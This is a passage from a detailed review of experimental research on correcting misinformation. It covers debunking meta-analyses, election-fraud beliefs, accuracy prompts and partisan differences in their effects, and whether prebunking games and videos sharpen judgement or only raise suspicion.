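| 20 (all the damage undone) | 60 | 0 | 30 |

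A score of zero therefore means that the correction undid half of the damage, which most people would not call a failure. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the method to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight the dieter failed to lose. (Chan and Albarracín used a more elaborate model than a simple average, but Simmons found that the two give nearly identical results.)

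The separate estimates of the correction effect and the persistence effect are much more informative. Chan and Albarracín, in their response to Simmons, put them at 0.39 and 0.34, both clearly different from zero. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that corrections undo about half of the effect of science misinformation, but that figure is only rough because the two estimates come largely from different experiments.

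Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the pooled figure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. By "debunking" they mean eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it, and they deny ever suggesting that corrections have no effect. Pooling also let them use more of the evidence, since only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also point to possible publication bias. Weak correction effects and weak persistence effects both seemed to be missing from the literature, perhaps because researchers tend to publish whichever result their field looks for, while the combined estimates looked more balanced.

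That balance doesn't rule out bias, because two opposite biases can offset each other in a combined plot while both estimates remain too large. But the bias is also a problem for the critics, because if researchers have left ineffective corrections unpublished, the true correction effect is probably smaller than 0.39.

The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have used the finding. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that took it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation don't work, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. Much of the difference comes from papers that quoted the combined result to argue that debunking fails. Chan and Albarracín don't count these papers because the papers cited the "debunking effect" rather than the "correction effect", a distinction few readers would notice.

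Both sides accept that corrections usually reduce false beliefs and seldom eliminate them, but they disagree about whether a reduction counts as success. Chan and Albarracín's stronger point is that science seems to be a hard area for corrections. Their correction effect of 0.39 is far below the 1.14 to 1.33 in an earlier meta-analysis of corrections in general. People often hold views about vaccines or the climate before an experiment begins, but not about an invented warehouse fire. Their 2023 analysis also found that corrections did worse on politically polarised issues and better when they were detailed. *The effectiveness of refutation text*, a separate meta-analysis of 294 effects, also supports using detail. It found that texts that state a scientific misconception and refute it reduced misconceptions more than texts that did not.

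### Party differences and beliefs about elections

In the first experiment on implied truth, the "disputed" tag lowered ratings of congenial false headlines by about 0.04 and of uncongenial ones by about 0.02. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people resisted corrections to protect their side. The drop may have been larger for congenial headlines partly because people believed them more to begin with, so their ratings had more room to fall.

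In the same experiment, the tag's effect did not differ significantly by partisanship. However, the published coefficients imply that the tag lowered ratings by about 0.036 among people who preferred Hillary Clinton and 0.027 among those who preferred Trump. Even with 5,271 participants, the margin of error is wide enough that the two effects could be equal, or the effect among Trump's supporters could be less than half as large. A somewhat weaker effect among Republicans would also fit Martel and Rand's results, because Republicans trust fact-checkers less and people who distrust them respond less to labels. The evidence supports the claim that labels help people in both parties, but not that they help both equally.

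Labels have performed worst on Trump's own claims about the 2020 election. PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* describes an experiment with tweets in which Trump alleged fraud. Some Trump voters, particularly those who knew more about politics, found the claims more truthful when the tweets carried Twitter's "disputed" tag. Biden voters hardly believed the claims with or without the tag. The participants came from a single online platform and the timing was unusual, so the result is weak grounds for reviving the general theory of backfire. It does suggest that a brief tag works poorly when a party's leader has made the claim and the party's voters distrust the platform.

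Belief in election fraud is also widespread and apparently sincere. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) reports that two-thirds of Republicans still rejected Biden's 2020 victory in June 2024 and cites survey evidence that they were not merely expressing party loyalty.

Berlinski and colleagues, in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2023), found that claims of fraud lowered confidence in elections and that fact-checks did not measurably restore it. By contrast, *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections* found that fact-checks of Trump's claims raised confidence in a nationally representative sample in the weeks before the 2020 election. The effect varied significantly by party, and there was no evidence that the fact-checks changed how people voted.

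Confidence in elections is harder to change than belief in a single claim. A voter can accept that one story about a voting machine was false and still think the election was rigged in some other way. A fact-check of one allegation gives that voter little information about how officials prevent fraud in general.

Broader information seems to do better. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*, tested two approaches in the United States and Brazil. In one, credible sources vouched for the integrity of an election. In the other, a prebunking message warned people about false claims and explained how officials secure the vote. Both increased the credibility of elections. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes the success of prebunking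 to facts about election security that people had not known. (Later sections cover prebunking in general, and election prebunks written by AI.)

In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) found that accurate information made Republicans substantially more confident in the integrity of elections, and that the gain lasted, even though these beliefs had proved unusually resistant to information. This result fits the view that many Republicans had never come across a good explanation of how elections work, and that earlier corrections were too narrow to provide one. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that loyalty makes Republicans immune to facts about elections.

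The source of the information probably matters too. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed a correction more when its source showed expertise and integrity. A politician can show integrity by speaking against their own side's interest, as when a Republican official vouches for an election that a Republican lost. Republicans cannot easily dismiss such a statement as partisan. Although an experiment can show every participant a credible speaker, in a real dispute few politicians on the losing side may be willing to speak, and their voters may not hear the ones who do.

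## Survey experiments on reminders to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are based on the inattention account, the idea that people could often spot a falsehood but aren't thinking about accuracy. Unlike fact-checks, which give people facts they lack, the prompts supply no facts about the claims people go on to see.

The main evidence for this account is a gap between what people judge accurate and what they would share. In an influential early experiment, researchers showed Americans political headlines, half favouring each party. They asked one group whether the headlines were accurate and another whether they would share them. According to DeSmog's *Nudging Social Media Users to Think Critically Helps Slow the Spread*, the second group chose to share 50% more false headlines than the first group rated as accurate. Participants were also 19 percentage points more likely to share headlines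 that suited their politics than headlines that didn't.

The same gap appears with COVID-19 news. In *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, participants rated 67.7% of true headlines and 40.9% of false ones as accurate, a difference of about 27 points. A separate group would have shared 54.1% of the true headlines and 48.3% of the false ones, a difference of only about 6 points.

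Some of this gap would exist even if everyone were paying attention, because people have good reasons not to share a true story, such as finding it dull. The figures for false headlines are more informative, because people were willing to share more of them than they believed. They must therefore have been willing to share some that they would have called false if asked.

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* considers whether people share falsehoods through inattention or on purpose, because they are trolling or want to cause chaos. A reminder about accuracy can help separate the two explanations, because it should change what inattentive people share but have little effect on people who already know a story is false.

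### How researchers prompt people

In the most common prompt, participants judge the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, which researchers sometimes present as a pretest for another study. They then say how likely they would be to share each of 20 to 30 other headlines. The control group answers only the sharing questions. Since the prompt contains no information about the later headlines, any improvement must come from knowledge or judgement that participants already had.

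The toolkit study compared several kinds of prompt among 9,070 American social media users in April and May 2020:

| What participants did before the sharing task | Change in the gap between true and false headlines shared |
|---|---|
| Judged one unrelated headline | About 3 points wider |
| Read four short media-literacy tips | About 3 points wider |
| Said how important it was to them to share only accurate news | About 3 points wider |
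| Judged a series of unrelated headlines and learned whether they were right | About 6 points wider |
| Read that most people think accuracy is important | No significant change |

The gap was small to begin with, so a gain of 3 points increased it by roughly 50%. The tips did no better than the single headline, which suggests that they worked mainly by drawing attention to accuracy, not by teaching people anything. This evidence is indirect, since two treatments can have similar effects for different reasons.

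Most prompts reduce the sharing of false headlines without increasing the sharing of true ones. In *Combatting social media fake news by endorsing accuracy*, Celadin and Capraro describe a variant in which people endorse a story's accuracy when they share it. This variant reduced the sharing of false headlines and increased the sharing of true ones.

Nearly all of these experiments use lists of headlines, whereas a real feed mixes news with posts from friends. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* tested prompts in a more realistic setting. The prompts improved the quality of the news people shared. They didn't affect "liking" or how often people shared social posts, which should reassure platforms that worry about losing activity.

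### Twenty experiments pooled

Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis covers 20 experiments that their own group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 American participants. They included every eligible study regardless of its result and analysed them all in the same way, so unpublished failures cannot explain the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share was:

| | Control group | After a prompt |
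|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| Gap | 0.055 | 0.095 |

Reminders to think about accuracy widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by about 72%. The 10% fall in willingness to share false headlines is a better guide to the practical benefit, because it reflects how much less false news people would share. After a reminder, participants were still about three-quarters as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

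Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible. In 15 of the experiments, Pennycook and Rand had other participants' ratings of how accurate each headline seemed, and these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the prompt's effect on sharing. This strongly supports the inattention account. It also shows the method's main limit, which is that a reminder to consider accuracy won't stop people from sharing a falsehood they believe and may discourage them from sharing a truth that sounds unlikely.

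The effect lasted at least as long as the survey. In eight experiments that recorded the order of the headlines, prompts widened the gap by 0.065 for the first four headlines and by 0.045 for the rest. The decline across the session was not statistically significant. Because the sessions were short, the experiments don't show whether one reminder still works the next day.

Prompts also seem to work only on people who are paying attention. In eight of the studies, about a third of participants failed most of the attention checks, and prompts had no detectable effect on them (an estimated effect of 0.007, compared with 0.039 for the others). Researchers measured attention after the prompt, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. The pattern is still a concern because someone scrolling through a feed can easily ignore a reminder.

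An internal meta-analysis cannot show whether other researchers would get the same result. Cambridge researchers Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) tested this in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* by repeating one of the COVID-19 experiments by Pennycook and colleagues. With 701 participants, they found no significant effect. As planned, they then collected more data, and with 1,583 participants the prompt widened the gap by 0.015, about half the original effect. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but they did not adjust for having tested the data twice, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

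The replication took place later in the pandemic, and its control group was already more discerning than the original study's. This may explain some of the shortfall, since Pennycook and Rand found that prompts help less when people already share more true news than false.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also noticed that the original researchers had predicted less sharing of false headlines but had found more sharing of true ones. Either change counts as better discernment because it widens the gap between the two, but only less sharing of false headlines reduces the spread of falsehoods. The replication and the pooled data both showed that reduction, so the original prediction now looks right, even though the original experiment did not support it.

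### The dispute over Republicans

The replication also led to a dispute over whether the prompt's effect depends on people's politics. The prompt widened the gap by 0.020 among Democrats, which was statistically significant, and by 0.008 among Republicans, which was not. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, the estimate was 0.004.

These figures are weak evidence that prompts fail among Republicans. The sample contained only about 490 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the prompts' effect on them ran from −0.007 to 0.023. That range includes both zero and the effect found among Democrats. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties (p = 0.28) or between Trump voters and everyone else (p = 0.08).

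In a 2022 letter to the journal *Psychological Science*, a group led by van der Linden made the stronger claim that prompts had "little to no effect" among Republicans. *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024) reports both this claim and Pennycook's objection to it. Much of the misinformation that researchers study in the United States is right-wing, so a method that failed with Republicans would hardly be worth using on a large scale.

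The two camps then agreed to analyse the same data together, an arrangement called an adversarial collaboration. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, the resulting 2024 paper, pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The researchers could not agree in advance on a single correct analysis, so they ran 70, varying how they defined party or ideology, which participants they excluded and which kinds of prompt they counted.

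Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the improvement was significantly smaller than among Democrats or liberals. According to Fleischman, prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. If people in both parties would otherwise share 35 out of 100 false headlines, Republicans would share about one to five fewer and Democrats about three to seven fewer.

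The 70 analyses all use the same experiments, so they are not 70 independent confirmations. They do show that the benefit among Republicans doesn't depend on one convenient way of handling the data. Whether the benefit is smaller for Republicans depends heavily on the choice of analysis. The difference appeared for prompts that ask people to judge a single headline, which the critics had named in advance as their critical test, but it was not consistent across other kinds of prompt or other definitions of party. The critics therefore saw their prediction as mostly confirmed, while Pennycook and Rand's group, which had regarded all 70 analyses as critical, saw a mixed result.

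Both camps could therefore be partly right. There is good evidence that the most common prompt works less well on Republicans, as the critics argue, but also that it works on them to some extent, as Pennycook and Rand argue. The phrase "little to no effect" blurs these two claims. An effect at the low end of the range for Republicans could fairly be called little, but the joint study does not support the claim that there is none.

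In Pennycook and Rand's data, the party difference in how well prompts worked was robust only on Mechanical Turk. Prompts still had a positive effect on Republicans there, but these Republicans were unusual because, without a prompt, they were about as discerning as Democrats in what they would share. In the more representative samples, Republicans were less discerning than Democrats. Pennycook and Rand therefore advise against using Mechanical Turk for strong claims about party differences.

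Even if reminders clearly had less effect on Republicans, that would not establish that Republicans care less about accuracy, because the parties could differ instead in knowledge or in trust in particular outlets. If members of one party find a set of false headlines more plausible for either reason, reminding them to consider accuracy will reduce their sharing of those headlines less.

*Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans’ belief* (2023) describes an experiment that tried to motivate 2,009 conservative Republicans to be accurate. Its messages presented accuracy as part of a conservative identity and linked it to patriotism and respect for tradition. Participants said afterwards that they valued accuracy more, but they were no better at judging headlines. It may be easy to change what people say they value without changing what they do. These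 participants may also have already been trying to be accurate but lacked the knowledge to do better.

### Results from 16 countries

Most research on accuracy prompts comes from the United States. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested them on 34,286 social media users in countries including Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Nigeria. The pandemic made this possible because people everywhere were hearing claims about the same subject. Each participant saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. One group judged the headlines' accuracy, and a second said whether they would share them. A third group answered the sharing question after judging the accuracy of an unrelated headline, and a fourth answered it after reading four media-literacy tips.

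In all 16 countries, people distinguished less between true and false headlines when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy, although large majorities said that accuracy was very or extremely important to them when sharing. On average, the prompt helped people share more discerningly, mostly by making them less willing to share false headlines. The tips helped about half as much. Participants in every country nevertheless rated the tips as more helpful, so asking users which method they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

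The prompt's effect varied considerably between countries, while the effect of the tips did not. The prompt tended to work better in countries where the gap between accuracy judgements and sharing was wider, with a correlation of 0.76. Arechar and colleagues take this as support for the inattention account. However, some of the correlation may be a statistical artefact. The researchers calculated both the gap and the prompt's effect by subtracting the same number, the discernment of the unprompted sharing group. If that number happened to be too low in one country, both the gap and the effect would be too high there.

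Comparing headlines avoids this problem, because a separate group rated their accuracy. The correlation between how inaccurate a headline seemed and how much the prompt reduced sharing was even higher, at 0.91. The evidence that prompts act on what people already find implausible is therefore stronger than the evidence about why prompts work better in some countries.

Prompts tended to work better in richer countries with more open political systems, which matters for any platform that wants to use the same prompt everywhere. Arechar and colleagues warn that prompts are unlikely to help where people cannot tell true headlines from false ones, or where a false claim is widely believed. Participants in India, for example, believed false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom did.

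### The pull of congenial headlines

In *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, Pit applied signal detection theory to the sharing decisions in the 16-country data. The prompt raised sensitivity (d') from 0.73 to about 0.84 and also made people less willing to share anything.

Pit's estimates imply that, for a typical participant and headline, the prompt lowered the chance of sharing a false headline from about 35% to 29%, but also slightly lowered the chance of sharing a true one, from about 63% to 61%.

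Pit also found that participants were more willing to share headlines that fitted their attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination, and that they distinguished less well between true and false when deciding which of these headlines to share. The prompt had no measurable effect on either tendency. Pit reached the same result with each of the nine ways of classifying headlines that produced a usable sample.

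Pennycook and Rand's American data on political headlines show a broadly similar pattern, although party loyalty is not the same as vaccine attitudes. Willingness to share was about 0.10 higher for headlines that suited people's politics than for those that didn't, which is three times the reduction that prompts produced for false headlines. Prompts widened the gap in willingness to share between true and false headlines by 0.015 more when the headlines suited people's politics, probably because people were more willing to share those headlines to begin with. That difference is too small to change people's preference for such headlines much.

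Republicans and Democrats who are prompted to think about accuracy will probably share fewer false stories, but the stories they do share will still tend to favour their own side. Inattention to accuracy can explain why prompts reduce the sharing of false stories, but not why people still strongly prefer stories that favour their side after they have thought about accuracy.

### Prompts beside other methods

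Accuracy prompts should affect belief less than sharing, because asking people whether they believe a claim already makes them think about accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested a prompt in an experiment where participants rated how believable claims were, including falsehoods written by AI. Compared with no intervention, the prompt widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.46). The interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit, but the result fits the idea that prompts help people use their existing judgement and do not improve it. For this reason, some researchers have combined prompts with prebunking, which the next section discusses.

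The main argument for prompts is that they take little effort to use. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that such nudges are relatively easy to add to social media and don't require people to sign up. Platforms also don't have to decide which posts are false. The Australian National Science and Technology Council's *Information resilience* (2026) still describes prompts to "think before sharing" as beneficial. Researchers have also run prompts as advertisements on Facebook and Twitter, in trials that a later section covers.

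It is hard to tell from separate studies whether another method would do more than accuracy prompts, because the results depend so much on the headlines and participants. *Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy", therefore tested nine interventions, including accuracy prompts, media-literacy tips, inoculation and debunking, in an identical setting with 33,233 Americans. Some of the health and political headlines were misleading instead of plainly false, which makes the test more like everyday news than the usual choice between true stories and fabrications.

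A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. People judging accuracy are already thinking about it, so their improvement suggests that inattention is not the only problem and that people also lack knowledge or skills that some interventions can supply. Inattention remains a good explanation for why people share stories they would not believe, but a platform that relied on prompts alone would do little about the falsehoods that people do believe.

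## Experiments on prebunking, and whether it sharpens judgement or spreads suspicion

Accuracy prompts depend on judgement people already have. Prebunking aims to add to it by preparing people for a falsehood before they meet it. The idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire studied persuasion in general, starting with beliefs so widely shared that people had never needed to defend them. Someone who has never heard an argument against such a belief may give the belief up easily when they first hear one. McGuire reasoned that hearing a weakened attack and a refutation would prepare people for stronger attacks, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

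*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that an inoculation message usually has two parts. A forewarning tells people that someone may try to mislead them, and a refutation gives them reasons to reject the misleading argument. In one study, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead the public about the climate, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation. This partly protected participants when they later saw the misinformation in full.

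An inoculation message can also protect people against arguments it doesn't mention. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation produced more resistance to persuasion than a purely supportive message or no message. Inoculation worked equally well whether or not the message had refuted the arguments people met later.

McGuire's approach has limits as a defence against false news. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that the approach assumes people's existing beliefs are accurate. Someone who already believes a vaccine myth has no correct belief to protect. Refuting a particular claim in advance also requires knowing which claim is coming.

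Researchers led by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden therefore began to warn people about techniques instead of claims. For example, a warning might explain how people use frightening language to make weak claims persuasive, rather than why a particular rumour about voting machines is false. Such a warning could help with rumours that nobody has invented yet, but it gives no facts about them, so it can improve people's judgement only if false claims use the technique more than true ones do.

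The vaccine comparison also has critics. A Boston Review piece on van der Linden's book *Foolproof* rejects its picture of misinformation as a contagious virus. Stafford has heard people dismiss inoculation theory as media literacy under a new name. Prebunking could work even if the comparison is poor, so the experiments matter more.

### What players do and viewers see

In the game Bad News, players choose which fake stories to post while watching two meters, one for followers and one for credibility. They earn a badge for each technique they use, and they lose if their credibility falls to zero. Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, takes about five minutes and covers three techniques: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

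A short video can reach people as an advertisement, whereas a game requires players who are willing to finish it. A typical video names a technique, explains how it misleads people and gives an example. Designers often choose fictitious, humorous examples so that neither political side feels attacked.

Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, tested six videos in two experiments with about 3,200 people. Three covered manipulation tactics, such as stirring up division between groups, and three covered faulty arguments, such as attacking an exaggerated version of what an opponent said (the straw man fallacy). A control group watched a video about freezer burn. Participants then rated how manipulative social media posts were, only some of which used the technique.

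All six videos made people rate the manipulative posts as more manipulative. Only two, on division and the straw man fallacy, significantly improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones. A third, on "moving the goalposts", seemed to make people more distrustful of both kinds of post. The other three did not significantly change ratings of ordinary posts or significantly widen the gap between ratings of the two kinds. If those experiments had included only manipulative posts, all six videos would have appeared to work.

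*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of surveys on prebunking videos, with 13 surveys and 19,735 people. The surveys used three videos made for a YouTube campaign before the 2024 European elections, covering scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. One aim was to learn whether such videos work on people aged 45 and over, which earlier research had left unclear.

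The videos helped people tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones, identify the tactic in use, and make better decisions about what to share. The effects were small, at about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, which means the average viewer would score higher than about 53% to 65% of people who had not seen the video. The 50-second videos improved judgements of manipulation more consistently than the 20-second ones, although both helped people name the tactic. The results also varied with people's own education and the level of education in their country.

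These results are good evidence that a very short lesson can teach people in many countries to recognise a manipulative tactic. But participants judged whether posts were manipulative, not whether they were true.

### Spotting manipulation and spotting falsehood

A true story can use frightening language, and a false one can be calm. To see why this matters for testing, imagine a reader who accepts 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, whether or not they are emotional. After watching a video about emotional language, the reader accepts 20 percentage points fewer emotional headlines, whether they are true or false:

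| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| After, if every false headline is emotional and no true one is | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| After, if half of the true and half of the false headlines are emotional | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

In the last two rows, the reader has learned the same thing, but one test shows a large improvement in judgement and the other shows only more doubt. Signal detection theory cannot fix this problem, because d' measures how well people separate the items they are given. If researchers write the false items to use the techniques the video teaches, a higher d' may not carry over to ordinary news.

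Real news probably lies somewhere between these two tests. Guo and colleagues found emotional appeals in about 65% of 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of which were false or misleading. So emotional appeals are common in misinformation, but this finding doesn't show how much less common they are in true news.

Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested the distinction between manipulation and falsehood in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Guo and colleagues report that prebunking against emotionally manipulative language improved people's ability to tell true from false only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt. One plausible explanation is that people who learn to recognise emotional manipulation do not automatically ask whether the claim behind it is true, and the prompt may lead them to do so. If so, a campaign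 that teaches people to spot manipulation techniques should also remind them to consider whether claims are true.

Prebunks about a single subject can have similarly narrow effects. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation built around accuracy made people slightly better at identifying false statements that favoured delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). It did not measurably improve their judgement of true statements, or of false statements that supported climate action. This analysis was exploratory, so the small gain needs confirmation.

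### Re-scoring the games

Many studies of prebunking cannot distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants and found that inoculation reduced the credibility of misleading content (d = 0.35) and people's willingness to share it (d = 0.23). But both outcomes concern misleading content only, so people who had simply become more suspicious of everything would produce the same result. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, only 12 of 42 studies reported how well people distinguished credible from false information. (Its methods are also in dispute, as *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (2025) shows.)

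Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the raw data from five papers on the Bad News and Go Viral! games. The original studies compared players' average ratings of true and false items before and after the game, usually on a seven-point scale. Two of the papers left the true items out of their main analysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and measured response bias separately, on an index from −1 to 1 where higher values mean more "false" answers.

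| Group | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 13,564 Bad News players (2019 paper) | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| 96 Bad News players (2020 paper) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 102 Tetris players, the control group (same paper) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 1,771 Go Viral! players (2021 paper) | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

The largest study seems to show that Bad News improves judgement a little, but it used only two true items, one about Donald Trump wanting a wall on the Mexican border and one about Brexit. Players already rated these at 6.10 out of 7 on average, because they had been hearing about both for years. Even a game that made people suspicious of all news would hardly lower those ratings, so it would appear to lower only the ratings of false items.

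The 2020 paper used less famous true stories, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. Only about 10% of ratings for its true items were at the top of the scale, compared with 60% in the 2019 paper. Players' AUC did not rise significantly with these items, but they rated both true and false ones lower. In another experiment with two sets of headlines, Bad News made players more doubtful of the set that was harder to judge and had no clear effect on the easier set.

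The original researchers compared average ratings, so they could have mistaken this doubt for better judgement. In one simulation by Higham and colleagues, making the raters stricter was enough to widen the gap between average ratings from 1.00 to 1.18.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results are strong evidence that the games made people more doubtful, but weaker evidence that they did not improve judgement. Several experiments had fewer than 100 players and only three true items, which makes each player's AUC very noisy. Bias is easier to detect because every item contributes to it, including the 18 false ones. For the 96 players in the 2020 paper, the data were about six times as likely if there was no improvement as if there was some, which is moderate evidence and leaves room for a small benefit.

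### Two larger re-analyses that disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which used data from 33 experiments and 37,025 people. They also used signal detection theory but reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to call everything false.

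This is the best evidence for prebunking. Stafford notes that the researchers registered their analysis in advance and published their data and code. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, which includes leading proponents of inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the flaw.

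Stafford also cites a study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) as independent evidence that inoculation makes people more sceptical without improving their judgement. However, Guo and colleagues treat the same study as evidence about fact-checks and media-literacy tips, so it provides little direct evidence about prebunking games or videos.

A third re-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people. This method compares several treatments at once by linking them through shared comparison groups. The analysis found that inoculation made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more doubtful.

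| | Evidence | Ability to tell items apart | Tendency to answer "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | No clear gain when true and false items were comparable | Higher |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos | Better | No change |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* | 30 experiments on many methods, including inoculation | No clear gain from inoculation | Higher |

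The network meta-analysis is an independent test of inoculation, but only a small share of its participants received it. The analysis uses "prebunking" broadly, to include media-literacy training, accuracy prompts, payments and writing letters to elders. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation, while 5,015 received media-literacy training.

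The inoculation estimate is therefore imprecise, with a change in d' of 0.002 and a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.14. The rise in AUC from 0.73 to 0.75 in the 2020 Bad News study would equal a rise in d' of about 0.09 if the two bell curves had equal spread, and the network meta-analysis cannot rule out a gain of that size. The meta-analysis also discarded middle answers on scales with an odd number of points, such as the seven-point scales common in inoculation research. A repeat analysis using only scales without a middle answer included no inoculated participants.

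The disagreement about ability may therefore be smaller than it looks. A small average gain could show up in data from 37,025 people but not in data from a few hundred. But the test items may inflate that gain. In most of the Bad News studies, researchers wrote each false item themselves, using one of the techniques in the game. Such items should favour people who have just played it, yet Modirrousta-Galian and Higham still found little improvement.

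The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain, because a larger sample should make a real shift towards "false" answers easier to see. Videos may cause less general suspicion than games. Only one of the six videos that Biddlestone and colleagues tested in 2025 seemed to increase overall distrust. But Simchon and colleagues report no added bias for games either, so the type of intervention cannot fully explain the disagreement. The choice of test items could also matter, since a general increase in doubt is hard to detect when the true stories are famous.

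Pfänder and Altay were still re-analysing interventions against misinformation in June 2025. They concluded in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025) that it was not yet clear whether such interventions improve people's judgement or just make them more sceptical. The most useful new evidence on prebunking would come from independent researchers testing it with a balanced mix of true and false published headlines, including some true ones that use manipulative language.

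### The "playbook" experiment

Guo and colleagues tried to avoid two of these problems in an experiment published in October 2026. They looked for techniques found in real misinformation instead of choosing techniques themselves. A language model labelled the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims from 236 organisations and 51 languages. Two researchers then sorted the labels into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy theories. The team called the result a playbook.

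They also tried to prevent general suspicion. Their full briefing taught people the 13 groups, how common each one was and which tended to appear together. People then practised on three claims and received feedback. The briefing also reminded participants that a claim is not false just because it uses a persuasion strategy, since honest people cite authorities and appeal to emotions too.

The experiment randomly assigned 749 American adults to the full briefing, one of three other versions or no briefing. Each person then rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were on a seven-point scale. The average gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Average ratings of true claims ranged only from 5.08 to 5.09 across the groups.

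The result was slightly more favourable on AUC, which was about 0.80 after the full briefing and 0.76 with no briefing. This difference was just significant (p = 0.047), but AUC was a secondary measure and this was one of several comparisons, so it doesn't overturn the main result.

The benefit was clearer for claims on topics unfamiliar to participants. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points for these claims (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 points for familiar ones. This makes sense, because people who know the facts have less need for clues from how a claim is written. Prebunking would also be most useful on unfamiliar topics, since fact-checkers often haven't reached new claims yet.

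However, the interval for unfamiliar claims almost includes zero, and participants rated their familiarity with the claims after the briefing, which could have affected their answers. Only 85% of people who received a briefing about strategies finished the experiment, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. The study gives fairly good evidence that teaching techniques need not reduce belief in true claims, but only tentative evidence that it improves judgement.

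### Does prebunking work across political groups?

Accuracy prompts may help Republicans less than Democrats, but the playbook results are weak evidence that the briefing helped Republicans more. Without a briefing, people who leaned Republican rated unfamiliar true claims 1.20 points above unfamiliar false ones, compared with 2.02 points for those who leaned Democratic. The full briefing widened this gap between true and false claims by an estimated 0.60 points among Republicans. The estimated effects for Democrats were close to zero.

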